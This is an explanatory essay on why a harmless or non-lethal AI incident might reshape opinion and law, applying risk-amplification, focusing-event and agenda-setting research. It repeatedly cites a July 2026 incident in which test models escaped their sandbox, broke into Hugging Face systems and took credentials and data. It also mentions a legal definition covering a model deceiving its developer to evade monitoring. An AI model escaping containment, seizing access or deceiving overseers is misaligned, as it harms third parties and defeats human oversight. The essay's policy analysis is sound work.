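# How a single non-lethal AI incident could reshape public opinion and regulation

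## Why harm and reaction can differ: the basic ideas

The reaction to an accident often has little to do with how many people it hurts. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, but people still remember it as a turning point for nuclear power. Many deadlier events, including train crashes, have changed very little.

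In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) counted strong public reactions to risks that experts consider minor among the most perplexing problems in risk analysis. Analysts usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences, so they treat a frequent small harm and a rare large one as equal if the products are equal. Most people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and how bad it could get. Conversely, Kasperson and colleagues observed that the public took little interest in well-documented hazards such as indoor radon, smoking, driving without seat belts and aflatoxins (potent carcinogens that mould can leave in peanut butter).

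The question became a practical one for artificial intelligence in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody died. Whether an event like that can reshape opinion and law depends on how public reactions arise, and accidents in other industries offer some evidence about this. Which AI incidents would provoke a large reaction, and whether that reaction would do any good, are separate questions.

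### What the terms mean

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm, or breaks a limit that people set to prevent harm. The Hugging Face intrusion qualifies on both grounds because the models escaped their restrictions and took credentials and some private data. Official definitions are often narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared them and found that they differ on whether harm must have happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act both require harm to have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public register, also accepts events that nearly caused harm.

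Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count before it hurts anyone, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's legislators first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, and later adopted California's wording. An event can therefore alarm the public greatly without triggering a duty to report it.

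A *non-lethal* incident causes no deaths, but it may cause injury, loss, humiliation, disruption or a breach of security. A chatbot that leaks its users' medical records does non-lethal harm that may be serious. A *near miss* causes no harm but could easily have done so, as when two airliners pass within metres of each other. International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

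A *signal event* affects people more through what they think it reveals about future danger than through the harm it did. Kasperson and colleagues took the idea from *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, and explained it by contrasting a train wreck with a small accident in a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory. The wreck may kill many people, but people think they understand railways. The smaller accident suggests that nobody properly understands or controls the technology, and so that worse may follow. Kasperson and colleagues also give the example of officials resigning on grounds of conscience, because people may conclude that the managers who stay are hiding something.

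A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) use a stricter definition from their co-author Thomas Birkland, a political scientist: the event must also be relatively rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and affect a definable place or community. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska meets this definition. They argue that the COVID-19 pandemic does not, even though it had killed more than two million people by the time they wrote, because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no geographical boundary, and it unfolded over months. Some signal events are also focusing events, but others are not. A frightening laboratory result that only engineers hear about is a signal to them, but it doesn't draw the attention of the public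 or policymakers.

In debates on AI risk, a *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that convinces people a catastrophe is possible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) applies the phrase to the July intrusion. But AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events from the history of other technologies, cites a definition under which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe, and the intrusion falls far short of that. The writer Gwern raises a deeper objection, prompted by the reaction to Sydney, an erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what one person takes for a warning another takes for a minor bug that a patch will fix. This seems right, and it applies to signal events as well. Nobody can tell from an incident's technical details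 alone whether it is a warning shot or a signal event.

*Salience* is how much attention people give an issue, as distinct from what they think about it. If someone has distrusted AI for years but only now names it when a pollster asks about the country's main problems, AI has become more salient to them, but their opinion of it has not changed. The newsletter essay *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes AI as rising in salience faster than any other issue, and adds that caring a lot about AI is no longer correlated with knowing a lot about it.

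A warning may carry further when the public is already paying attention to the issue. Fortune (2026) compares several researchers who quit AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, when most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT and there was no public backlash. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, when much of the public saw the company's troubles as boardroom drama. According to Fortune, a resignation in February 2026 came almost exactly when the mood turned. These cases are too few, and the people and their warnings too different, to isolate the cause, but they suggest that predicting a reaction from the event alone is risky.

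### Large compared with what?

An *outsized response* is a public or regulatory reaction much larger than the reaction to other events with similar direct harm. Suppose two companies each lose the records of a thousand customers, one through a careless employee and the other through an AI agent acting on its own. If only the second incident leads to a parliamentary inquiry and a new law, the response to it is outsized.

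That comparison leaves open whether the inquiry was a good idea. Critics of research on risk amplification have long complained that it implicitly judges the public's reaction. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, an essay on public alarm over a stricken cruise ship, argues that showing people reacted too much requires a measure of the right amount, which the amplification framework does not supply. Experts can then dismiss a legitimate political demand by calling the worry "amplified". Comparing events with one another does not require that measure. The AI agent in the example may have exposed a fault that thousands of other companies share, in which case legislators had good reason to treat it differently from the careless employee.

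The comparison still needs a fair set of events, which is hard to assemble for AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report. Dramatic, novel, plainly AI-related events with vocal English-speaking victims get through most easily, while dull events that provoked no reaction tend to go missing. If so, a researcher who relies on these databases will underestimate how unusual the strong reactions to famous cases were.

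### Four things an incident can change

Kasperson and colleagues list many secondary effects of a risk event, including lost sales, higher insurance costs and protests. For AI policy, most of the effects that matter are changes in attention, opinion, company conduct or binding rules. Attention shows up in news coverage and in which issues people name as important. Opinion is what people want done, or whom they trust. Company conduct means the changes firms make to their own products and procedures. Binding rules are those a regulator or court can enforce.

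Public attention, new law and learning do not always follow an event together. School shootings in the United States regularly command attention but seldom lead to new law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict between rival advocates, who flood the debate on a bitterly divided issue with their own accounts of the problem to crowd out the other side. The Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even a new statute is weak evidence that anyone has learned much, since many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes.

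Companies can change their conduct before any legislature acts. After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the internal model mainly responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs and began to build more isolated test environments. Such measures may improve safety more in the short run than a statute that takes two years to pass. But a company can usually drop a voluntary measure as freely as it adopted it, so counting these measures is a poor substitute for counting rules.

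### What a harmless accident reveals

Some of the gap between harm and reaction may be bias or media excitement. Some of it is sound inference. A person thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain technology is poorly controlled. Then an accident happens, of a sort that is eight times as likely if the technology is poorly controlled as it would be otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the person to multiply the odds by eight:

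$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 8=\frac{8}{19},\qquad \frac{8}{8+19}\approx 0.30$$

The belief rises from 5% to about 30%, although the accident hurt nobody. The increase depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the accident than the other does, not on the number of victims.

A revision of that size can have large consequences for policy. Suppose the technology has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people if it is poorly controlled, and a 0.01% chance if it is well controlled. The person should then expect an average of about six deaths a year before the accident and about thirty afterwards. Someone who judged the accident only by its death toll, which was zero, would miss this reason to act.

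The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the accident is eight times as likely under poor control, and people can reasonably disagree about that number. A sceptic might say that companies now run so many AI agents that one would eventually break out even under good control. If the accident is only one and a half times as likely under poor control, the belief that control is poor rises from 5% to about 7%. Details that come out later can raise the ratio again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, and that the company failed to act on several such signs. A well-run laboratory is less likely to let that happen, so the missed alerts are evidence of poor control even though the break-in alone may not be.

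The effect of one incident also depends on past experience. *Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin* (2024), a paper on how unsupported beliefs take hold, gives the example of a person who has eaten pigeon 999 times without falling ill and estimates the probability that it is safe at 1000/1001. One bad meal lowers that to 1000/1002, a change of about one in a thousand. For a dish nobody has tried, the same formula starts at one half, and a single illness lowers it to one third. New technologies resemble the untried dish, so a single accident can rationally move opinion a long way.

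Treating an event as something new can also move opinion too far. The diner who falls ill after eating pigeon with pumpkin might have blamed the pigeon and scarcely changed any belief, because plenty is already known about pigeon. Treating the combination as new produces a large revision from a single case. According to the paper, such an estimate is highly uncertain and may still spread through a community by imitation. Similarly, the July intrusion barely shifts an estimate if it is counted as one more computer break-in among thousands, but shifts it a good deal if it is counted as an early case of AI models attacking an outside company without human direction. The second description seems more informative, though a sample of one or two is very small.

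*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes a large shift in one person's view after the Hugging Face incident. The writer had read arguments about AI catastrophe for years and found them intellectually convincing, but before the incident had deep down stayed sceptical that serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years. This is one account from a person who already knew the arguments, and someone new to them might not have drawn the same lesson.

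Most people seem to draw the opposite lesson from events that end harmlessly. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take greater risks. According to an article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health and safety, the research is unequivocal that near misses reassure people far more often than they alarm them. The same researchers distinguish a "resilient" near miss, in which good work prevented the accident, from a "vulnerable" one, in which only luck did. Bayes' rule can account for both. If the safeguards held, the event is evidence that they work and should lower the estimate of danger. But these are largely two ways of seeing the same event, and AIHA's article describes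 safety professionals as almost the only people who routinely see the warning before something bad happens.

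## How a small event grows: the social amplification of risk

Before a small event can change a law, people who were nowhere near it have to hear about it and decide that it concerns them. At each step, somebody can drop the story or make it more alarming. Roger Kasperson, a geographer at Clark University, and seven co-authors described these steps in a 1988 paper. Researchers still start from it to explain why a small accident had large effects, although it is much better at describing such cases than at predicting them.

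Kasperson and colleagues took the metaphor of amplification from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives signals from a source, strengthens some, weakens or deletes others, adds a few of its own and sends the result on. They admitted that this model is too simple for people, who also judge a message by its sender. For example, a press release from the nuclear industry is likely to reassure fewer people than the same words from an independent scientist.

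### From the event to its ripples

Information about an event spreads through society, and then society responds. The table divides this process into six steps. Public concern about the risk can weaken at any step.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | How attenuation can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A hazard, such as a reactor or a contaminated food | Facts that somebody could observe and report | Nobody detects the event, or experts measure only part of it |
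| Information channels | Observations, expert findings, rumours | News stories, official statements, conversations | Few people report it, or other news crowds it out |
| Amplification stations | Messages from several channels | Shorter, reworded and reweighted messages | Editors, officials or friends leave out the alarming part |
| Interpretation | The reworked messages | A judgement of what the event means | People treat it as a familiar kind of accident |
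| Behaviour | That judgement | Boycotts, protests, complaints, new precautions | People decide to tolerate or ignore the risk |
| Ripple effects | Changed behaviour | Lost sales, new rules, distrust of related technologies | The effects stop at the firm or town directly involved |

Filtering can begin before any journalist hears of the hazard. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already anxious about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from air, which amplified one part of the risk and attenuated another.

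Kasperson and colleagues expected the effect of information about an event to depend on how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what its words call to mind. They cite the sociologist Allan Mazur, who studied coverage of Three Mile Island and of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Mazur argued that the sheer quantity of coverage had shaped the issues. Repetition also reminds people of earlier accidents. Disputes between experts tend to increase concern about a hazard that people already fear, because outsiders may conclude that nobody understands it. During the Three Mile Island accident, the public heard an especially dramatic claim, that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days.

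The effect of wording is easier to miss. A message about pollution may contain a measurement, an inference that the amount is dangerous, a judgement that it exceeds what is acceptable, and a symbol such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message's effect. A reporter makes this kind of change by writing that an AI model "escaped" where an engineer would have written that it exceeded its permissions, though both descriptions may be accurate.

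The amplification stations include scientists, public agencies, news organisations, campaign groups, circles of friends and anyone else who hears the news and repeats it. Each notices only some of the incoming signals, interprets them, attaches values to them and checks the result against what its peers think. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a restatement of the idea after three decades of research, describes an experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and others in which people passed information about a risk along chains of ten. The messages became shorter, less accurate and more different from one another, even without a newspaper or a campaigner with something to gain.

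People interpret the messages partly through mental shortcuts and partly through loyalties. If a political movement takes up a risk as its cause, its members and opponents may interpret later evidence according to which side they are on, and their views become hard to change. People may also attach a stigma to a place or product and avoid it. Years after a clean-up, a neighbourhood's name can still deter buyers who don't know how contaminated it is now.

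Ripple effects reach people who had no part in the event. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French producers of the same cheese at first celebrated their rival's misfortune. But buyers judged Vacherin as a whole, and worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made the cheese. An accident at one AI company might hurt its competitors in the same way.

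The effects can also cross from one technology to another. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues describe workshops in which members of the British public discussed new methods of removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Participants said experts had told them that fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, was safe, and asked why they should believe assurances about carbon removal. The fracking controversy had damaged trust in the people giving the assurances, and that distrust carried over to a technology that works quite differently.

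An event can affect public opinion even after news coverage of it fades. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes research by Lynn Frewer and colleagues on opinion about genetically modified food after worrying but unpublished findings set off a burst of news coverage. People's estimates of the risk rose with the coverage and seemed to fall as it declined. But their estimates of the benefits stayed lower for at least a year, so a pollster who asked only about risk would have wrongly concluded that opinion had recovered.

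Social responses can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are by far the riskiest phases of operation. Fear of vaccines is a clearer case, because people who refuse vaccination are more likely to get infected and to infect others. Attenuation, when society responds too weakly to a risk, can do at least as much harm. In the United States, a muted response to early warning signs about opioids helped addiction and overdoses grow into a national emergency.

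### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* offers an explanation for why people find one accident ominous and shrug off another. Slovic asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 qualities, such as how new they were, how controllable, and how likely to kill many people at once. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings.

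Slovic described two factors that shape how people perceive a hazard. The first is dread, which is high when people feel that they cannot control the hazard, that it could be catastrophic or fatal, and that those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. The second is how unknown the hazard is, which is high when it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scores high on both factors, while bicycles and swimming pools score low on both, although they kill people every year.

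Dread was the more important of the two in ordinary people's judgements. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they called it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed annual deaths. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Laypeople meant something broader by "risk" than the experts did. Ignorance alone does not explain the difference, since laypeople who were asked to estimate annual deaths gave figures fairly similar to the official ones.

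Slovic and two colleagues, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, also asked how far an accident involving each hazard would serve as a warning that similar or worse ones might follow. This "signal value" depended on the hazard's position on the two dimensions and was highest for hazards that were dreaded and poorly understood. That fits the earlier contrast between a train wreck and a small reactor accident, because people learn more from an accident when the hazard is unfamiliar, and what they may learn matters more when they dread the hazard.

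Slovic's dimensions are based on average ratings by groups of people, so they describe hazards better than they describe any individual. The ratings also came from questionnaires, not reactions to real events. Jagiello and Hills (2018) came closer to studying such reactions with another chain experiment. They gave the first person in each chain balanced information about a high-dread or low-dread topic, and each person then wrote a message for the next. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, and the effect was stronger for the high-dread topic. Showing participants the original balanced text again did not undo the bias. If this holds outside the laboratory, an accurate account that a company publishes a week after an alarming rumour will probably do little to correct the public's impression.

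There are signs of a similar pattern in how people talk about AI. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about AI's dangers and the other about chatbot addiction. Difficulties with self-control, such as compulsive use, were the most common subject, but fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. People who join such forums are already worried, and language models did much of the sorting, so the study is a poor guide to how the wider public feels. Its results do fit Slovic's finding that the most common harm need not be the most frightening.

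### Why counting deaths is not enough

Before Slovic's work, several analysts had hoped to express the social cost of an accident as a function of the number of people it killed. Most of their proposals had roughly this form:

$$C(N)=kN^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of deaths in a single accident, $k$ converts the result into money or some other unit, and $\alpha$ determines how fast the cost grows with the number of deaths. If $\alpha$ is 1, one accident that kills 100 people costs society as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If $\alpha$ is 2, it costs 100 times as much as those 100 accidents combined. Many analysts preferred a value above 1, because society seems to react more strongly to one plane crash than to the same number of deaths spread over many car crashes.

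In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reviewed several empirical studies and argued that no function of the number of deaths, $N$, had enough support to guide policy, because the impact of an accident depends partly on what people think it portends. The Three Mile Island accident killed no one, so the formula $N^\alpha$ gives it a cost of zero for every positive value of $\alpha$. Yet it devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power.

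They wanted analysts to trace the events likely to follow an accident instead. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of a small leak that would do $10 million of damage and kill nobody. If the leak happens, there is a 30% chance that regulators will close every similar plant for inspection, at a cost of $2 billion. The expected direct damage is $100,000 a year. With the closures included, the expected cost is

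$$0.01\times(\$10\text{ million}+0.3\times\$2\text{ billion})=\$6.1\text{ million a year}$$

An owner who looks only at the direct damage will therefore spend far too little on preventing the leak. Slovic concluded in 1987 that it may be worth spending more to prevent accidents with high signal value than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

The $2 billion may not be wasted, since the inspections could find the same faulty valve in a dozen other plants. Kasperson and colleagues similarly called social amplification a corrective mechanism that brings a narrow technical assessment closer to a full account of the risk. The 1984 argument establishes that indirect effects can be much larger than direct ones, but whether they do more good than harm depends on the case.

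The replacement is also harder to use than the discredited formula, which required only a number of deaths. Somebody now has to forecast how journalists, regulators and customers will react, and nobody knows how to estimate numbers like the 30% in the example well.

### A comparison of 128 events

Three Mile Island is a striking example, so it may not be typical. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in *The social amplification of risk*, tried to find out what usually happens by comparing 128 hazard events, from natural disasters to chemical accidents. They recorded each event's physical consequences, including deaths, injuries and the number of people exposed, and took the amount of press coverage from a news database. Laypeople rated how they perceived each event and how they would respond to it, and experts estimated its social, economic and political impact.

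Press coverage was roughly proportional to an event's physical consequences. An accident like Three Mile Island is therefore an exception, and alarming but harmless incidents usually don't become national crises.

Perceptions of risk, and people's readiness to act on them, were more strongly related to how many people an event had exposed to danger than to how many it had killed or injured. This matters for non-lethal incidents because they can expose many people without hurting any. A leak that endangers half a million people and injures none is one example, and a fault in an AI model used by hundreds of millions is, in a looser sense, another.

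More coverage went with more public concern, but the researchers found little support for the idea that people's perceptions simply mirror what they read. Blame seemed to matter a good deal. When people blamed an event on incompetent managers, it caused more concern than its physical effects would suggest, presumably because such managers will make other mistakes.

These correlations leave the causes unclear. A larger accident causes more deaths, more articles and more political trouble, so coverage and political impact would be correlated even if newspapers had no influence. The experts who estimated the impacts had presumably read the newspapers too, and may have remembered the heavily covered events as the important ones. The finding about exposure is less open to this objection than the findings about the press, because an event exposes people before anyone writes about it.

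### Objections and replies

The longest-running complaint is that "amplification" implies there is a right amount of concern. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip, two early critics, objected that the framework treats the experts' view of a risk as correct and everything that happens afterwards as distortion.

Kasperson and colleagues had denied this in the original paper, writing that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. Their denial is not wholly convincing, because both the puzzle they set out to solve and their examples of attenuation depend on a gap between the experts' view and the public's, and in practice they treat the experts' assessment as the baseline.

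Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett later proposed studying how people come to see one another's reactions as exaggerated or complacent, without deciding who is right. Residents may think that an agency is playing down a leak while the agency thinks that the residents are panicking, and a researcher can explain both views. This is a fair way to study a controversy, but it is less useful to a legislator, who has to decide whether the residents are right to worry. Researchers who applied the social amplification framework to the opioid crisis similarly found that it gave them no way to judge whether society's responses were appropriate.

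The essay from the James Hutton Institute adds that researchers often don't make clear whether the coverage or the risk has grown. Coverage can grow without adding to the danger, since a thousand articles about a leak do not make the chemical more poisonous. Extra reactor restarts, however, do create extra danger. Much of the confusion would disappear if researchers said whether they meant news coverage, perceived risk, physical danger or economic loss.

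A more damaging objection is that the framework can explain almost any outcome after the event, so it doesn't predict any. If a laboratory accident causes an uproar, a researcher can point to dramatic headlines and distrust of the managers. If it doesn't, the same researcher can say that the stations attenuated the signal. The 1988 paper called the idea "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. In 2022, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues described it as a framework and not a theory, and conceded that it still does not predict social outcomes. They defend it as a way to organise evidence and generate hypotheses that researchers can test separately.

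That defence is reasonable up to a point, and some of the separate tests have produced surprises. In an experiment by Nathalie Popovic and colleagues, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down when they passed the information on. Such a result can show that a particular link in the chain is wrong, but it cannot refute the whole framework, which allows for attenuation at every step. Anyone who uses the framework to forecast the reaction to an AI incident is relying on narrower claims, such as Slovic's about dread and unfamiliarity, and should look at the evidence for those.

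The third complaint is that the framework dates from the age of newspapers and television. In 1988 fairly few editors decided what most people would hear about a distant accident. Now anyone can publish, and software on social platforms determines which posts are promoted and which are buried. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues accept that this is a real challenge. Platforms make money from posts that provoke moral outrage, and because software ranks the posts, part of the amplification is no longer social in the ordinary sense. They also cite research showing that people use debates about risk to promote themselves, which gives them a reason to post even when they have nothing to report.

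The list of stations extends fairly easily to platforms. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) studies anxiety about privacy after X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms of service. It treats the change as the original signal and X itself as one of the stations that intensified the reaction. The company was therefore both the source of the perceived risk and the owner of the channel through which people complained about it, a position that nothing in the 1988 list quite matches.

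Amplification is harder to measure. Researchers often count shares and reposts and treat the total as amplification. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* summarises work by Jamie Wardman and Ragnar Löfstedt, who point out that a message can spread more widely without amplifying the risk to the same degree. For example, ten million people may share a video of a robot falling over because they find it funny. A post can also alarm one audience and reassure another, so that an average over all users shows no change.

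Security incidents are a more relevant test of the framework for AI. In *Resonant Risk*, Khan (2026) compared six cases from computer security and AI-generated misinformation. In one, the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in a software update and used it to enter US government agencies and large companies. Khan rates the attack's technical severity as very high but its public resonance as only moderate. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, did less direct technical damage but eroded trust more. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices.

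The contrast is plausible, and Slovic's dimensions suggest a reason for it. An intrusion through a software update is hard to picture, and few people felt personally threatened by it, whereas anyone can imagine being fooled by a fake video. But the ratings are Khan's own interpretation, not survey results. Khan also included only cases that had received measurable attention and had observable social consequences. This excludes severe incidents that nobody noticed, which would be the most useful comparison.

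In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) collected 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021 that used the general vocabulary of risk, then used a computer model to sort them into topics. Most studies start with a famous event and search for articles about it, which almost guarantees that the event will look important. In this larger sample, only 14 events stood out from the usual risk coverage in their categories. Coverage of other risks fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers believe nobody had shown empirically before. An accident's timing may therefore matter as much as its nature. An AI incident in the spring of 2020 might have had all the dread and novelty that Slovic describes and still have received very little coverage.

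## How public attention turns into rules

Even an incident that dominates the news for a week usually doesn't change the law. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a simpler process, in which problems with a new technology pile up, the public demands action and policymakers respond with new rules. This may not happen quickly. In a 2025 survey cited in the essay, 72% of American adults had concerns about AI, yet Congress was then considering a bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years.

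### Three streams and a window

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published a study of how issues reach the US federal government's agenda. He described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that flow separately most of the time, so a solution often comes before the problem. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) contrasts Kingdon's account with the textbook sequence, in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out the options and the politician picks the best one.

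The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to fix. Statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events add to it. In the policy stream, researchers, officials, congressional staff and interest groups circulate proposals and revise them, often for years, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and politicians' sense of the national mood.

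A policy window opens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and those in power have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. An accident or an election can open one. Somebody usually has to connect these three streams, a role Kingdon called the policy entrepreneur. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define policy entrepreneurs as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting a change. A senator's aide might keep a draft bill on AI audits for three years and then present it as the remedy the morning after an AI incident, even if it doesn't fit the incident very well.

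Most policy windows close unused because attention moves on much faster than people can write a law. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only if policymakers already know of a solution. If so, politicians could lose interest in a frightening incident with no agreed remedy sooner than in a milder one for which a bill is already drafted.

Later researchers split the window in two. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a model by Herweg and colleagues in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a "decision window" determines whether it becomes law. Øvald later argued that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, which politicians must then negotiate into a policy. A minister's promise of new AI rules the day after an incident is such a commitment. At the decision stage, vetoes, party discipline and the number of seats each party holds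 matter much more than public alarm.

The three streams are easier to identify afterwards than in advance. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge that researchers use the central terms inconsistently. Almost any law that passes will have had a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians behind it. The account is more useful for identifying what a stalled bill lacks.

### Why similar shocks have different effects

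Under Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time, which leaves officials and companies little time to prepare their own account of it. Many AI incidents don't meet this condition because the developer finds out first and chooses when to announce them.

Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention they will attract or what will come of it. He found that their effects differ between policy areas. According to Signé, the differences depend on how interested the public already was, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Kingdon similarly thought a major event would hold attention only if it reinforced awareness of a problem "already in the back of people's minds".

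DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that one-off events tend not to open policy windows. These windows open when experience with a problem accumulates, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions. A non-lethal AI incident that leads to new rules is therefore likely to be the latest in a series, even if people remember only that one.

The way people describe an AI incident may also affect whether politicians respond. A 2024 study by Schiff, summarised by Signé, compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Policymakers' attention to AI in general followed the public's. This was true when people discussed AI's economic effects but not when they discussed its ethics, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. Schiff's data predate the recent rise in attention to AI, so the pattern may have changed.

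### Long calm, sudden change

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies hardly change from year to year but a few change enormously. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) attribute the calm periods to limited attention. Congress can debate only a few large issues at a time, so it leaves thousands of others to specialists.

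When one interest dominates such a group, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. It controls the decision-making institutions and relies on a favourable public image of its subject. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise. As opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage, people who had stayed out felt entitled to take part, and the monopoly began to collapse.

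*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) associates the calm periods with negative feedback, which works like a thermostat by counteracting change. If a regulator becomes stricter, for instance, the industry complains to legislators, who restrain the regulator. Sudden change involves positive feedback, in which each move makes the next more likely. For example, when politicians talk about an issue, the public worries more, which leads politicians to talk about it more.

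Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy in the late 1960s as an example of a burst of policy change. Press coverage of crime, public concern and congressional hearings rose together while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the main cause, because all three were closely linked. They also concede that their theory cannot predict when the next burst will come in a given field.

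Advocates who fail in one institution can try another. Most of the action on tobacco came from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted, rather than from Congress. A burst of attention can also create new agencies, which keep making policy long after the public has lost interest.

### How repetition makes a claim credible

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein argued that this shortcut can combine with social pressure to produce an *availability cascade*, in which each repetition of a belief makes it seem more plausible to the next person who hears it.

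Part of the process is informational. Suppose people start out evenly divided on whether a technology is dangerous, and each privately sees a piece of evidence that points the right way two times out of three. The first two people say in turn what their own evidence suggests, and both say "dangerous". A third person has evidence that it is safe. The two earlier statements each double the odds of danger and the third person's own evidence halves them:

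$$\frac{1}{1}\times 2\times 2\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{2}{1}$$

The third person's sensible conclusion is still "dangerous" whatever their own evidence shows, so they repeat it. Their statement adds no information, so everyone later is in the same position. If the technology is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people are both wrong, and a thousand people may then repeat their mistake. Nobody in the example has behaved irrationally, a point Kuran and Sunstein also stress.

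The other part is reputational. An engineer who thinks an AI incident was minor may not say so because colleagues would call the remark complacent. Other people then hear no dissent and assume that everyone agrees. In a company where optimism is the norm, the same pressure can keep people from voicing concern. Kuran and Sunstein allow for such local cascades within a single group.

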